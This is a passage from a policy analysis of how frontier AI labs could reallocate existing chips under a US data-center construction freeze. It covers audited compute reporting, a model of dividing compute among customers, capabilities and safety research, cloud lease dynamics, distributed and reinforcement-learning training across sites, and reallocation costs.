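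The proposal depends on audited reports of how labs use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) set out the steps in a longer version published under the same title. A lab would log the chip type and GPU-hours of every job, and for most jobs also the user and the data involved. It would convert the hours to a common unit such as the H100e, then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research.

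The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would also include an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the lab had classed as outside capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a lab tried hard to cheat, for example by mislabeling research or using chips outside the audited pool.

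Such reports would replace much of the guesswork about labs' spending with data on chip time. They would not by themselves show the size of a final training run, because experiments and training both count as capabilities research. A regulator could also ask for the largest job's share of chip time, which could be calculated from the underlying logs.

A lab under a cap on research could still double its largest run if it stopped most of its experiments. Nineteen percent of OpenAI's American compute in mid-2026 was about 590,000 H100e, more than twice the cluster that pretrained GPT-6.

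An alternative policy is a deployment lag, which forbids labs to use their newest models for research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a lag of perhaps nine months. A lag wouldn't directly restrict how a lab divides its chips, so under a construction freeze the lab could still move any number of them to training. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that a combination would be best if it were politically feasible.

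### Gan's model of the split

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled the losses from taking compute away from customers or research. Gan assumes that a lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. In the model, a regulator wants more safety research, to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI, and must decide whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research. The regulator must keep the loss to customers within a set limit and may not delay any stage of AI progress by more than 12 months.

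The value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so when the lab cuts the customers' share:

fraction of service value lost = 1 − √(share kept ÷ original share)

If customers' share of the lab's compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they lose 11.5 percent of the value they get from it, the loss budgeted in Gan's main comparison. They lose 29 percent if their share is halved, and 50 percent if it is cut by three quarters. The first chips a lab takes from customers therefore reduce that value the least per chip.

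Research also has diminishing returns to compute. Its pace rises with the square root of the compute it gets, and with the ability of the AI models that assist it. Halving research's share of compute slows it to 71 percent of its former pace if AI ability and total compute stay the same. The slowdown also affects customers, because better models reach them later.

In Gan's main comparison, moving one percentage point of the lab's compute from customers to safety work reduces the value of the service customers receive by 0.39 units. Moving it from research instead reduces that value by 0.66 units if customers could immediately use the chips freed when research finishes, and by 0.37 if they couldn't. A point taken from research also reduces risk by 25 percent more than one taken from customers, because slower research gives safety work more time. For the same reduction in risk, customers therefore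 lose less if the compute comes from their own share when they could use the freed chips immediately, and from research when they couldn't.

The answer also depends on how much of its compute the lab already spends on research. If research takes more than 64 percent, taking a percentage point from it causes little delay, and research is the better source in both cases. Anthropic spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the chips from research. But that 73 percent includes free users and staff's own use of models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

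Gan's result also depends on the square-root rule for research. If the exponent is above 0.85 instead of 0.5, a lab loses less by taking compute from customers in both cases. The sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.78, close to that threshold.

For a lab that wants a larger training run, the model is most useful for estimating how much customers would lose from rationing. If the lab moves 10 of the customers' 45 points to capability research, research speeds up by about 10 percent and customers lose 12 percent of their service value. The lab can't use the model to decide whether to take chips from experiments, because the model combines experiments and training into a single use.

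In the model, the lab's total compute also doubles every six months, which shortens the delay caused by cutting research. Halving research's share delays the end of an 18-month program by 4.1 months with that growth and by 7.5 months without it. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), calculates that a lab starting a year late would need an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to match a full-speed lab's research path, because its compute would have quadrupled by then. Under a freeze that forbids chip replacement, the late lab would still need half.

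## How much could cloud companies take from other users?

If construction stopped at the end of 2026, frontier labs could probably take 0.8 to 2 million H100e from other American users within a year, and 2.5 to 5.3 million within three years. Additional chips could move between labs. These ranges are rough because most cloud contracts are private and the best-documented transfer, Anthropic's lease of a rival's data center, was unusually easy.

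### Who can decide to move a chip

The owner of a chip can give it new work only if nobody else has a right to use it. Google can move a chip from YouTube's recommendations to Google DeepMind without asking anyone outside the company. It can't do that with a chip it has rented to Anthropic for several years, even though DeepMind competes with Anthropic. Until the contract ends, Anthropic decides what the chip does and can switch it from serving customers to training. If the contract allows it, Anthropic can also sublet the chip to another company and keep paying Google.

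Sometimes the chips' legal owner has almost no say over how they are used, because it exists to hold them and collect rent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one such company, which bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

People and businesses that use finished AI models have the weakest claim on the chips that run them, because few have reserved any capacity. As of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That is less than its revenue for the third quarter.

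The Moratorium Act as written would probably not restrict any of these decisions. A new lease changes who uses a server without changing the data center. Moving the server to another building, however, might count as an upgrade to that building.

### Expiring contracts, buyouts and internal uses

The simplest way to take a chip from a tenant is to wait until the contract ends, but this would free little capacity in the first year of a freeze. If every cloud contract lasted three years and started when its chips began running, about 8 percent of the American chips running at the end of 2026 would come free in 2027, about a quarter in 2028, and nearly two thirds in 2029. The first share is small because American capacity has grown so fast that few of those chips date from 2024.

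Many contracts are shorter or easier to end. SpaceX says its contracts typically last three years and that either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Cloud companies also sell some spare capacity at a discount on the condition that they can take it back within minutes.

When chips become available, a lab has to outbid everyone else who wants them. OpenAI and Anthropic have already been doing this, and Epoch AI considers them the most likely cause of a roughly 30 percent rise in hourly GPU prices in early 2026.

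A lab that can't wait could pay a tenant to leave early, or buy the tenant and take over its contracts. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere was renting SpaceX's chips, according to ZURB's *spacex now rents ai compute to anthropic and google*. SpaceX presumably wanted the software, but the purchase also gave it control over a tenant's computing needs.

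Financial trouble at neoclouds, specialist firms that rent out AI chips, could also free chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers, and predicted that many of the 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk competes with these firms, so his forecast is not neutral. A freeze would also help any neocloud whose chips were already running, because its customers would have fewer alternatives.

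Google and Meta can shrink their recommender systems and other internal uses without anyone's permission, and these occupied about 1.4 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2025. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, but so far it has evidently preferred to rent more rather than take the same number of chips from its cloud customers or its own products. It pays SpaceX about $920 million a month (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*) in a deal that runs until June 2029 (INDmoney, *How SpaceX’s AI Problem Became A $26B Google and Anthropic Deal*).

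### The Colossus 1 lease

xAI built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models. When Anthropic rented it in May 2026, the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth 280,000 to 300,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimates. The lease also covered part of Colossus 2 and originally cost $15 billion a year.

The companies have since enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared SpaceX's June prospectus with the one Anthropic filed in October:

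| Term | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total if the deal runs its full term | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side may first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements |
| Earliest exit, after 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |
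| End of term | May 2029 | During 2029 |

SpaceX turned over the capacity to Anthropic in about two months, charging a reduced fee in May and June and the full rate from July. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), cloud agreements that SpaceX signed that quarter had brought in $1.6 billion by the end of June. Even if other tenants paid some of that, Anthropic must have been using a large part of the capacity within weeks.

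SpaceX could move so fast because it had little to give up. In May it was already training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reported that SpaceX told investors it had enough capacity for its tenants as well as its own training and inference. ZURB adds that xAI had struggled to run Colossus 1 well, with slow responses and chip bottlenecks.

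Customers weren't filling the site either. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), about 117 million people a month used Grok's features in early 2026. ChatGPT had around a billion users a week. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $818 million. How busy Colossus 1 was just before the lease is unclear, but a profitable cloud company with full data centers would have had much more to lose by leasing one out.

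Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said the company would use the chips for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). A site built for training therefore served customers instead. This could still have helped Anthropic's training by freeing other chips for research.

The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs. If the roughly 105,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells, the whole lease provided about 550,000 H100e, or 3.4 percent of the AI compute then running in the United States. At the same price per H100e, $3.1 billion a month would rent nearly 1.4 million H100e, and Google's payments would rent another 400,000.

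Those two amounts add up to more than SpaceX had. Its AI capacity was 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, probably 1.3 to 1.7 million H100e, and it needed some of that for Grok. SpaceX must therefore be adding chips for its tenants, charging more per chip, or both. Chips that it installs during the lease are new capacity rather than capacity taken from other users, and a strict freeze would have blocked them.

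The lease can also be undone quickly. On June 1, SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had reason to stress this, because it was arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic and that it needn't publish the contracts. It has since become much more dependent on Anthropic. One unnamed customer provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic.

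*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links Anthropic's return to a loss to the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute that quarter, about half its compute bill. Neither company has said that the two sums are the same money. If they are, Anthropic got almost all of its short-term compute from one rival with spare chips and hardly any by outbidding ordinary cloud tenants. In that case, there is very little evidence that a lab can quickly take chips from tenants who need them.

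### Servers that developers don't need

In late 2026, some smaller developers also had more chips than they could use. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups had quietly begun trying to rent out servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). The startups appear to have signed contracts for more capacity than their businesses needed.

There is no reliable public estimate of how much capacity this involves. Users other than the five labs, Google and Meta had very roughly 5 million H100e in the United States by the end of 2026, if their share of the compute outside the labs stayed the same. If a tenth of that were surplus, it would be 500,000 H100e, about the size of the June lease from SpaceX. But it would be spread over many sites, with too little at each for a frontier run, and a lab would mostly use it for experiments or to serve customers.

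Surplus capacity is cheap to move because tenants that must pay for idle servers, such as startups, will accept any rent that covers part of the bill. A freeze would probably shrink this surplus. Startups that expect to find more chips later can release some now, but they would have a reason to hoard them once nobody could build new data centers.

### How long commitments hold chips in place

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in an amended filing on November 2. It raised the total to $900.9 billion in a further amendment eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

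Three cloud companies account for at least $276 billion of Anthropic's commitments, with about $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as each company delivers the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

Commitments like these make it hard for anyone else to get the chips. Amazon can't reassign Anthropic's capacity to a higher bidder, and Anthropic saves nothing by giving it up unless it finds another customer to take it over. The commitments don't restrict how Anthropic uses the chips, so it can still move them from serving customers to training. Long contracts therefore keep chips available for frontier training if a frontier lab holds them, but make chips harder to get for that purpose if the holder is another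 business, such as a bank or a video company.

Labs also commit to less compute than they might need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, because it could not pay for the excess capacity if demand fell short. When sales exceed that scenario, the company rents short-term compute and replaces it as long-term capacity arrives.

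### Contracts for unbuilt sites

Most of the computing capacity Anthropic has promised to pay for wasn't running when it filed. At its third-quarter rate of $9.9 billion a quarter, it would spend about $168 billion on compute by the end of 2030, so more than 60 percent of the $451.6 billion due by then must be for additional capacity. The gap looks even larger when measured in power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a tally by The Information of at least 14.8 gigawatts signed since October 2025, when Anthropic had 1 to 2 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and plans to have 30 by 2030.

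A freeze would stop suppliers from delivering much of what Anthropic has committed to buy. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of its commitments either carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, facilities or regulatory approvals. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. A national freeze could easily prevent suppliers from meeting such conditions at American sites, and Anthropic would then owe nothing for the affected commitments. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027, so these contracts can't be supplying many of the chips it uses now.

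The remaining commitments would be weaker under a freeze than they look. Anthropic must pay Google for capacity it doesn't use, but not for capacity Google never delivers. American contract law also generally excuses a party from doing what a new law forbids, unless the contract assigns that risk to that party. TeraWulf, for example, has agreed to lease Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in 2027 and 2028. If a freeze stopped construction, TeraWulf might not owe damages for failing to finish, but it would still have the debts on a half-built site.

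Anthropic's largest risk would be having chips but no data center space to install them in. In the facilities it leases directly, it tries to avoid this by securing space early and ordering accelerators only when its needs are clearer. But under its $161 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, it might have to pay for hardware that arrived before a hall was ready for it. A freeze that allowed operators to fill finished halls would reduce that risk. Otherwise, Anthropic could try to install the chips abroad, if the Act's export ban allowed it.

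Under a construction freeze, labs would have large budgets for capacity that no one could build, and would spend some of the money bidding for chips already running. Tenants with long contracts would keep their contracts or ask a high price to leave. Owners would gain wherever a contract let them cancel.

Under a freeze, Anthropic would want to keep every chip, including those it leases from SpaceX. But SpaceX could use its right to end the lease on 90 days' notice to demand more money or take the chips back to train Grok. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as the contracts allowed, Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May 2027. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would give up this capacity first, since it is expensive and either side can end the lease. That is sensible while replacements are on the way, but less so under a freeze.

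### How much could change hands in one and three years

The estimate below assumes a freeze that starts at the end of 2026 and forbids chip replacement. It also assumes an American stock of 27 million H100e, with the five labs' share at 65 percent, up from 55 percent a year earlier, and the rest split among other users in the same proportions as at the end of 2025. It excludes about 0.4 million H100e that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models.

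| Present user | Capacity (million H100e) | Could move to another lab or from outside to a lab within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenants and other outside users | 6.1 | 0.6–1.5 (10–25%) | 2.1–4.3 (35–70%) |
| Google's and Meta's recommenders and other products | 2.9 | 0.15–0.45 (5–15%) | 0.4–1.0 (15–35%) |
| The five frontier labs | 17.6 | 0.5–1.2 (3–7%) | 1.1–2.6 (6–15%) |
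| Total | 26.6 | 1.3–3.2 | 3.6–7.9 |

The totals are 5 to 12 percent of the national stock within one year and 13 to 29 percent within three. Only the capacity in the first two rows would add to the labs' combined compute, because the third row is capacity that one lab gives up to another, as SpaceX did.

The percentages are judgments. The one-year range for outside users is based on expiring contracts, short-notice clauses and subleases freeing 20% to 40% of their capacity, and on labs winning somewhat more than half of that. Nearly all of today's contracts will have ended within three years, so the three-year range depends on whether banks, drug companies, smaller developers and the hyperscalers' own AI teams can match the labs' bids. Google and Meta could move chips faster than the table shows, but those chips help sell the advertising that pays for much of their AI research.

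The only precedent for a transfer between labs is the June lease, which covered nearly 6 percent of the five labs' American capacity at the time. That is close to the top of the one-year range for such transfers. A second transfer of that size would need another lab with chips to spare, and a freeze would make spare chips rarer.

The rows could well all reach their upper ends together, because those all depend on how much the labs are willing to pay. A freeze that allowed chip replacement would lower the figures, since owners could install new chips for the labs instead of displacing other users. The figures would also be lower if the government gave priority to hospitals, the military or other favored users. The table counts every chip equally, but the oldest ones, whose contracts end first, are the least useful for a frontier run.

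## Which of these chips could work on one training run?

About half of the AI compute running in the United States is probably at sites large enough to help pre-train a frontier model. Most of the rest could only generate outputs or data for such a model. Site size matters because chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, and links between buildings are usually much slower than links inside them.

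Distance between chips limits training less than it used to. Google and OpenAI have trained frontier models across several data centers, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), and reinforcement learning lets distant chips do part of the work with much less communication.

### What the chips exchange

Pre-training repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how each parameter should change to predict that text better, and update the model. The gradient is the list of these changes, with one number per parameter.

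A frontier model is far too large for one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes. That would fill 200 H100s before they had any room for the text they were processing. Labs therefore divide the work in three main ways:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients at the end of each step.
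- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results, called activations, from one layer to the next.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic inside each layer. They have to combine partial results several times per layer, and none can continue until all have finished.

These methods move very different amounts of data. *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) describes MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, 70 layers, and 6,144 activations per token between layers. The table shows how much data each of two sites would send the other in one training step if they split a model of this shape, using 16-bit numbers and a batch of 100 million tokens.

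| Method | What the sites exchange | Terabits each way per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The gradient, once | 16 |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, where the model is cut | 10 |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, four times per layer | About 2,750 |

Labs keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack, where links are fastest. In the hardware that *AuroraRL* (2026) compares, chips exchange 7,200 gigabits per second (Gbps) within a server and 800 Gbps within a data center, but only 0.5 to 1 Gbps between two cloud companies' sites. Pipeline parallelism needs less bandwidth, but chips holding later layers sit idle until they receive output from the chips holding earlier layers. Data parallelism is usually the simplest way to join distant sites.

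### Failures and mixed chips

In ordinary data-parallel training, one broken chip can stop all the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates this with a deliberately high failure rate, one failure per chip per year. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the cluster's time goes to useful work.

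| Chips | One group that stops for each failure | One group that can continue with fewer chips | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |

The largest American site probably has around 600,000 chips, so the middle row is the most relevant. Real losses should be smaller if chips fail less often, but the simulation suggests that a lab would want to divide a very large run into separate groups even if all its chips were at one site.

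Mixing chips also wastes time, because the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Google's team combined two generations of TPU and added some random variation in speed. The slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest. When every group waited for the others, only 84 percent of the chips' time was useful. When the groups didn't have to wait, all of their time was useful and the model, which was small at 2 billion parameters, was about as accurate. Combining chips from different makers, as Anthropic might want to do, would be harder because they need different software and round numbers differently.

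### Several sites joined by fiber

Two sites can train one model synchronously if the link between them is fast enough. In May 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The run kept over 96 percent of the speed of a single site, according to Aigazine. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that Google used data parallelism across neighboring buildings for Gemini 2.5.

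Suppose a lab splits 100,000 H100s equally between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. It trains a model with 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of which are active for each token (the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth). With batches of 100 million tokens and 35 percent utilization, the computing time per step is:

6 × 288 billion × 100 million ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.35) ≈ 5 seconds

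At 16 bits per parameter, each site has to send 32 terabits to the other. The signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, so nearly all of the delay depends on bandwidth. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) reports a simulation in which one wavelength of light in a fiber carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second, or about 830 Gbps, over that distance. A pair of fibers can carry 64 wavelengths in each direction.

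| Link | Time to exchange gradients | Effect on a 5-second step if the chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps business internet | 53 minutes | About 640 times as long |
| One wavelength | 38 seconds | Nearly 9 times as long |
| One fiber pair | 0.6 seconds | 12% longer |
| Three fiber pairs | 0.2 seconds | 4% longer |

The lab can hide part of the delay by sending data while the chips compute. Larger clusters need more bandwidth. A million H100s would finish the same step in half a second, so they would need about ten times as much fiber to keep the lost time at 4 percent. The lab could use bigger batches instead of adding fiber, but beyond a certain size, extra tokens in a batch improve the model very little.

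Epoch AI analyzed a much more ambitious case, in which 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber train a 72-trillion-parameter model. It estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

A construction freeze might make such a network harder to build than its price suggests. The Moratorium Act probably wouldn't stop companies from laying cable between sites, but the plan also needs about 240 new switches in each data center, and installing them could count as an upgrade. Companies that had already linked their sites would have an advantage. Microsoft, for example, is building a network to train models across regions.

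### Methods that synchronize rarely

Labs without fast links between sites can use DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the total change in its parameters. The system averages the changes from all sites, updates the shared model, and sends it back.

DiLoCo's developers found that sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance. In the two-site example, 500 steps take about 42 minutes. At 4 bits per parameter, each site would have to send 8 terabits every 42 minutes, an average of just 3.2 Gbps.

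The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a central cluster. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also reports that the method loses efficiency with more sites or more steps between exchanges, though with few sites it can outperform ordinary data parallelism.

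Newer versions seem to reduce this loss. *MuLoCo* uses a different optimizer and remains competitive with standard training at 15 billion parameters. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets each site continue without waiting for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used this method to train a model across four American regions more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

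| Test | Model size | Sites | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 340 billion | 2 | Long-distance data-center network | Less than 4% slower |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Scattered contributors | Internet | 16% of time spent synchronizing |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 | 2–5 Gbps | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 8, simulated | 0.84 Gbps | 69.8% accuracy on text tasks, against 70.1% |

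The evidence for these methods comes from small runs. Training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Google's team found that the method compares better with standard training as models grow, but a lab that relied on it for a frontier run would take a substantial risk.

Decoupled DiLoCo could also use chips that are free only at night. Google simulated this by starting with four groups of chips and doubling the number for part of the run. Training time fell by 25 percent. With conventional data parallelism, the extra chips made the run 2 percent slower, because adding them and synchronizing over longer distances took time.

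Training over the ordinary internet is much further from the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralized runs. It concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet was technically feasible, but that organizers probably couldn't gather enough chips this decade. Hyperscalers have less of a problem gathering chips because they already own most of them.

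### Reinforcement learning on distant chips

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts can be separate from those that update the model. The generating chips receive a copy of the model, work independently, and send back text instead of exchanging gradients, which are far larger.

They also need much less memory. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits in two servers with eight H100s each. Sending it over a 10 Gbps link takes 13 minutes, and sending only the weights that changed can be much faster. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating chips typically need new weights at intervals of a few minutes to tens of minutes. Labs can also let the chips work with a slightly outdated model while the new weights arrive.

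ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, already uses TensorHub in production. The system can send weights to a separate data center, which helps when a company's inference chips are not where it trains. In tests across data centers, it cut the idle time of the chips that generate attempts by a factor of up to 19. *ROSE* (2026) uses spare capacity on chips that serve customers, and *ECHO-2* (2026) keeps training in one place while machines of different types in different places generate the attempts.

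How many chips could work this way depends on how much of reinforcement learning is generation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a standard count of two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to learn from it, which makes generation about a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation takes a much larger share of chip-time, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory while generating. For the same reason, a chip's H100e rating is a poor guide to how well it generates outputs.

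Generation made up 43.8 percent of the cost of reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, grading 12.7 percent and updating the model 43.5 percent. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports an experiment with three generating chips for every training chip, in which the training chips still waited 30 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues cite systems in which generation takes more than 90 percent of the time. For a well-balanced system, 55 to 75 percent is a reasonable range for generation and grading together.

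The share of reinforcement learning in the whole run is harder to establish. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The model has 42 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 25 to 35 percent utilization, pre-training would cost $12 million to $17 million. Reinforcement learning was therefore about 13 to 18 percent of the combined cost of the two stages, which leaves out an intermediate training stage.

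Other developers may use much more. Anysphere said it spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 coding model than went into pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied infers that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at frontier labs too, but a specialized coding model is weak evidence. Kourabi and Patel do report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model. Its gains over the 18 months of those releases therefore came mostly from post-training.

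A plausible range for frontier runs in 2026 is 15 to 50 percent of chip-time. Generation and grading would then make up about 8 to 38 percent of the whole run. If a lab moved all of that work to distant inference chips, its main cluster could support a run about 10 to 60 percent larger. Inference chips beyond that would help only if the lab used more reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which a freeze would give it a strong reason to do.

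### The largest sites

Epoch AI gives these estimates for the largest American AI data centers now running. The last column assumes a national stock of 27 million H100e at the end of 2026.

| Site | Users | Power of computing equipment (megawatts) | H100e | Share of US stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anysphere, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 5.5% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 3.8% |
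| New Carlisle (Project Rainier), Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 3.0% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 2.9% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 2.8% |

The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and the sites change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts.

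Abilene alone has about four times the computing capacity that OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-6. It therefore looks physically possible for OpenAI to gather the 0.8 to 1.6 million H100e estimated earlier for one run. The low end would fit inside Abilene, but the high end would require a second site, such as Fairwater Atlanta, which is about 1,400 kilometers away and shared with Microsoft.

Google could combine more compute than rankings of single sites suggest. Its three sites around Columbus, Ohio, have about 520,000 H100e in total, based on Epoch AI's site data, though none has more than about 220,000. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a similar group of Google campuses around Omaha, Nebraska.

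### Sorting the national stock

The same site data, which include some projections for late 2026, show about 30 American sites with at least 100,000 H100e each. Together they have about 10 million H100e, a reasonable minimum for the compute that could help with frontier pre-training. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so there are probably other large sites. If a third of the remaining American capacity is at sites this large, the total is about 16 million H100e.

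Most of the stock is less than two years old, so age rules out few chips. Location and networking rule out many more for pre-training. The table's discounts are rough judgments of how much less useful work a chip would do than the same chip in a well-run single-site cluster.

| Group | US capacity, end of 2026 (million H100e) | Possible use | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at large sites with fast internal networks | 10–16 | Pre-training, and everything below | 5–15% with fiber between sites; 15–35% without |
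| Smaller clusters and servers designed for inference | 8–14 | Generating outputs or data | 10–40% |
| Isolated servers, and old chips or chips with little memory | 1–4 | Small experiments | 80–100% |

The discount for large sites with fiber accounts for synchronization, failures and some mixing of chips. For sites without fiber, the upper end is based on Epoch AI's calculation that DiLoCo with eight sites loses a third of the compute. Chips that generate attempts lose time waiting for new weights, and some of their attempts are too outdated to use.

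These discounts reduce OpenAI's potential gain modestly. Without the discounts, the company could make its largest run three to seven times bigger. A 15 percent discount on the added chips lowers that to about three to six times, and a 35 percent discount lowers it to 2.5 to 4.5 times.

Chips that can't be used in a pre-training run can still free up others that can, as Colossus 1 may have done for Anthropic. Most of the capacity that labs could get from outside tenants is probably in smaller clusters, but a lab could serve its customers from those clusters and use its own large sites for training. The second group in the table therefore helps a lab that serves many customers from its large sites more than one that already serves them from elsewhere.

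## What would reallocation cost?

Adding 500,000 H100e to the cluster that pretrained GPT-6 would triple its size. At late-2026 rental prices, moving that much compute to a training run for 100 days would cost roughly $3.5 billion to $4.6 billion. A lab that took all of that compute from serving paying customers and couldn't rent replacements would instead lose perhaps $6 billion in sales. The leading labs could afford either amount, though a construction freeze would probably raise both.

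### Rent, lost sales and lost customers

The cost depends on what happens to the work the chips were doing. If the lab rents other chips for that work, the cost is the rent, and customers notice no difference. If the lab could have sublet the chips, the cost is the rent it gives up. For chips taken from experiments, the rent is a rough minimum, since a lab presumably values its research at least that much.

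If the lab can't find replacements, it serves fewer customers and loses revenue. It saves very little because it pays for the chips however it uses them. Some customers may also stay away after the run ends, and the cost of reallocation includes the future revenue lost from them.

Adding the rent to the lost sales, however, counts the same loss twice. Suppose an H100e rents for $3 an hour and brings in $8 an hour from customers. If a lab moves it to training and rents a replacement, the lab pays $3 an hour and keeps the $8 in sales. If it can't rent a replacement, it loses the $8 but pays no rent. The two measures can be added only when they apply to different chips, for example if a lab rents replacements for 300,000 of the 500,000 and cuts service instead of replacing the other 200,000.

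### Rental prices in 2026

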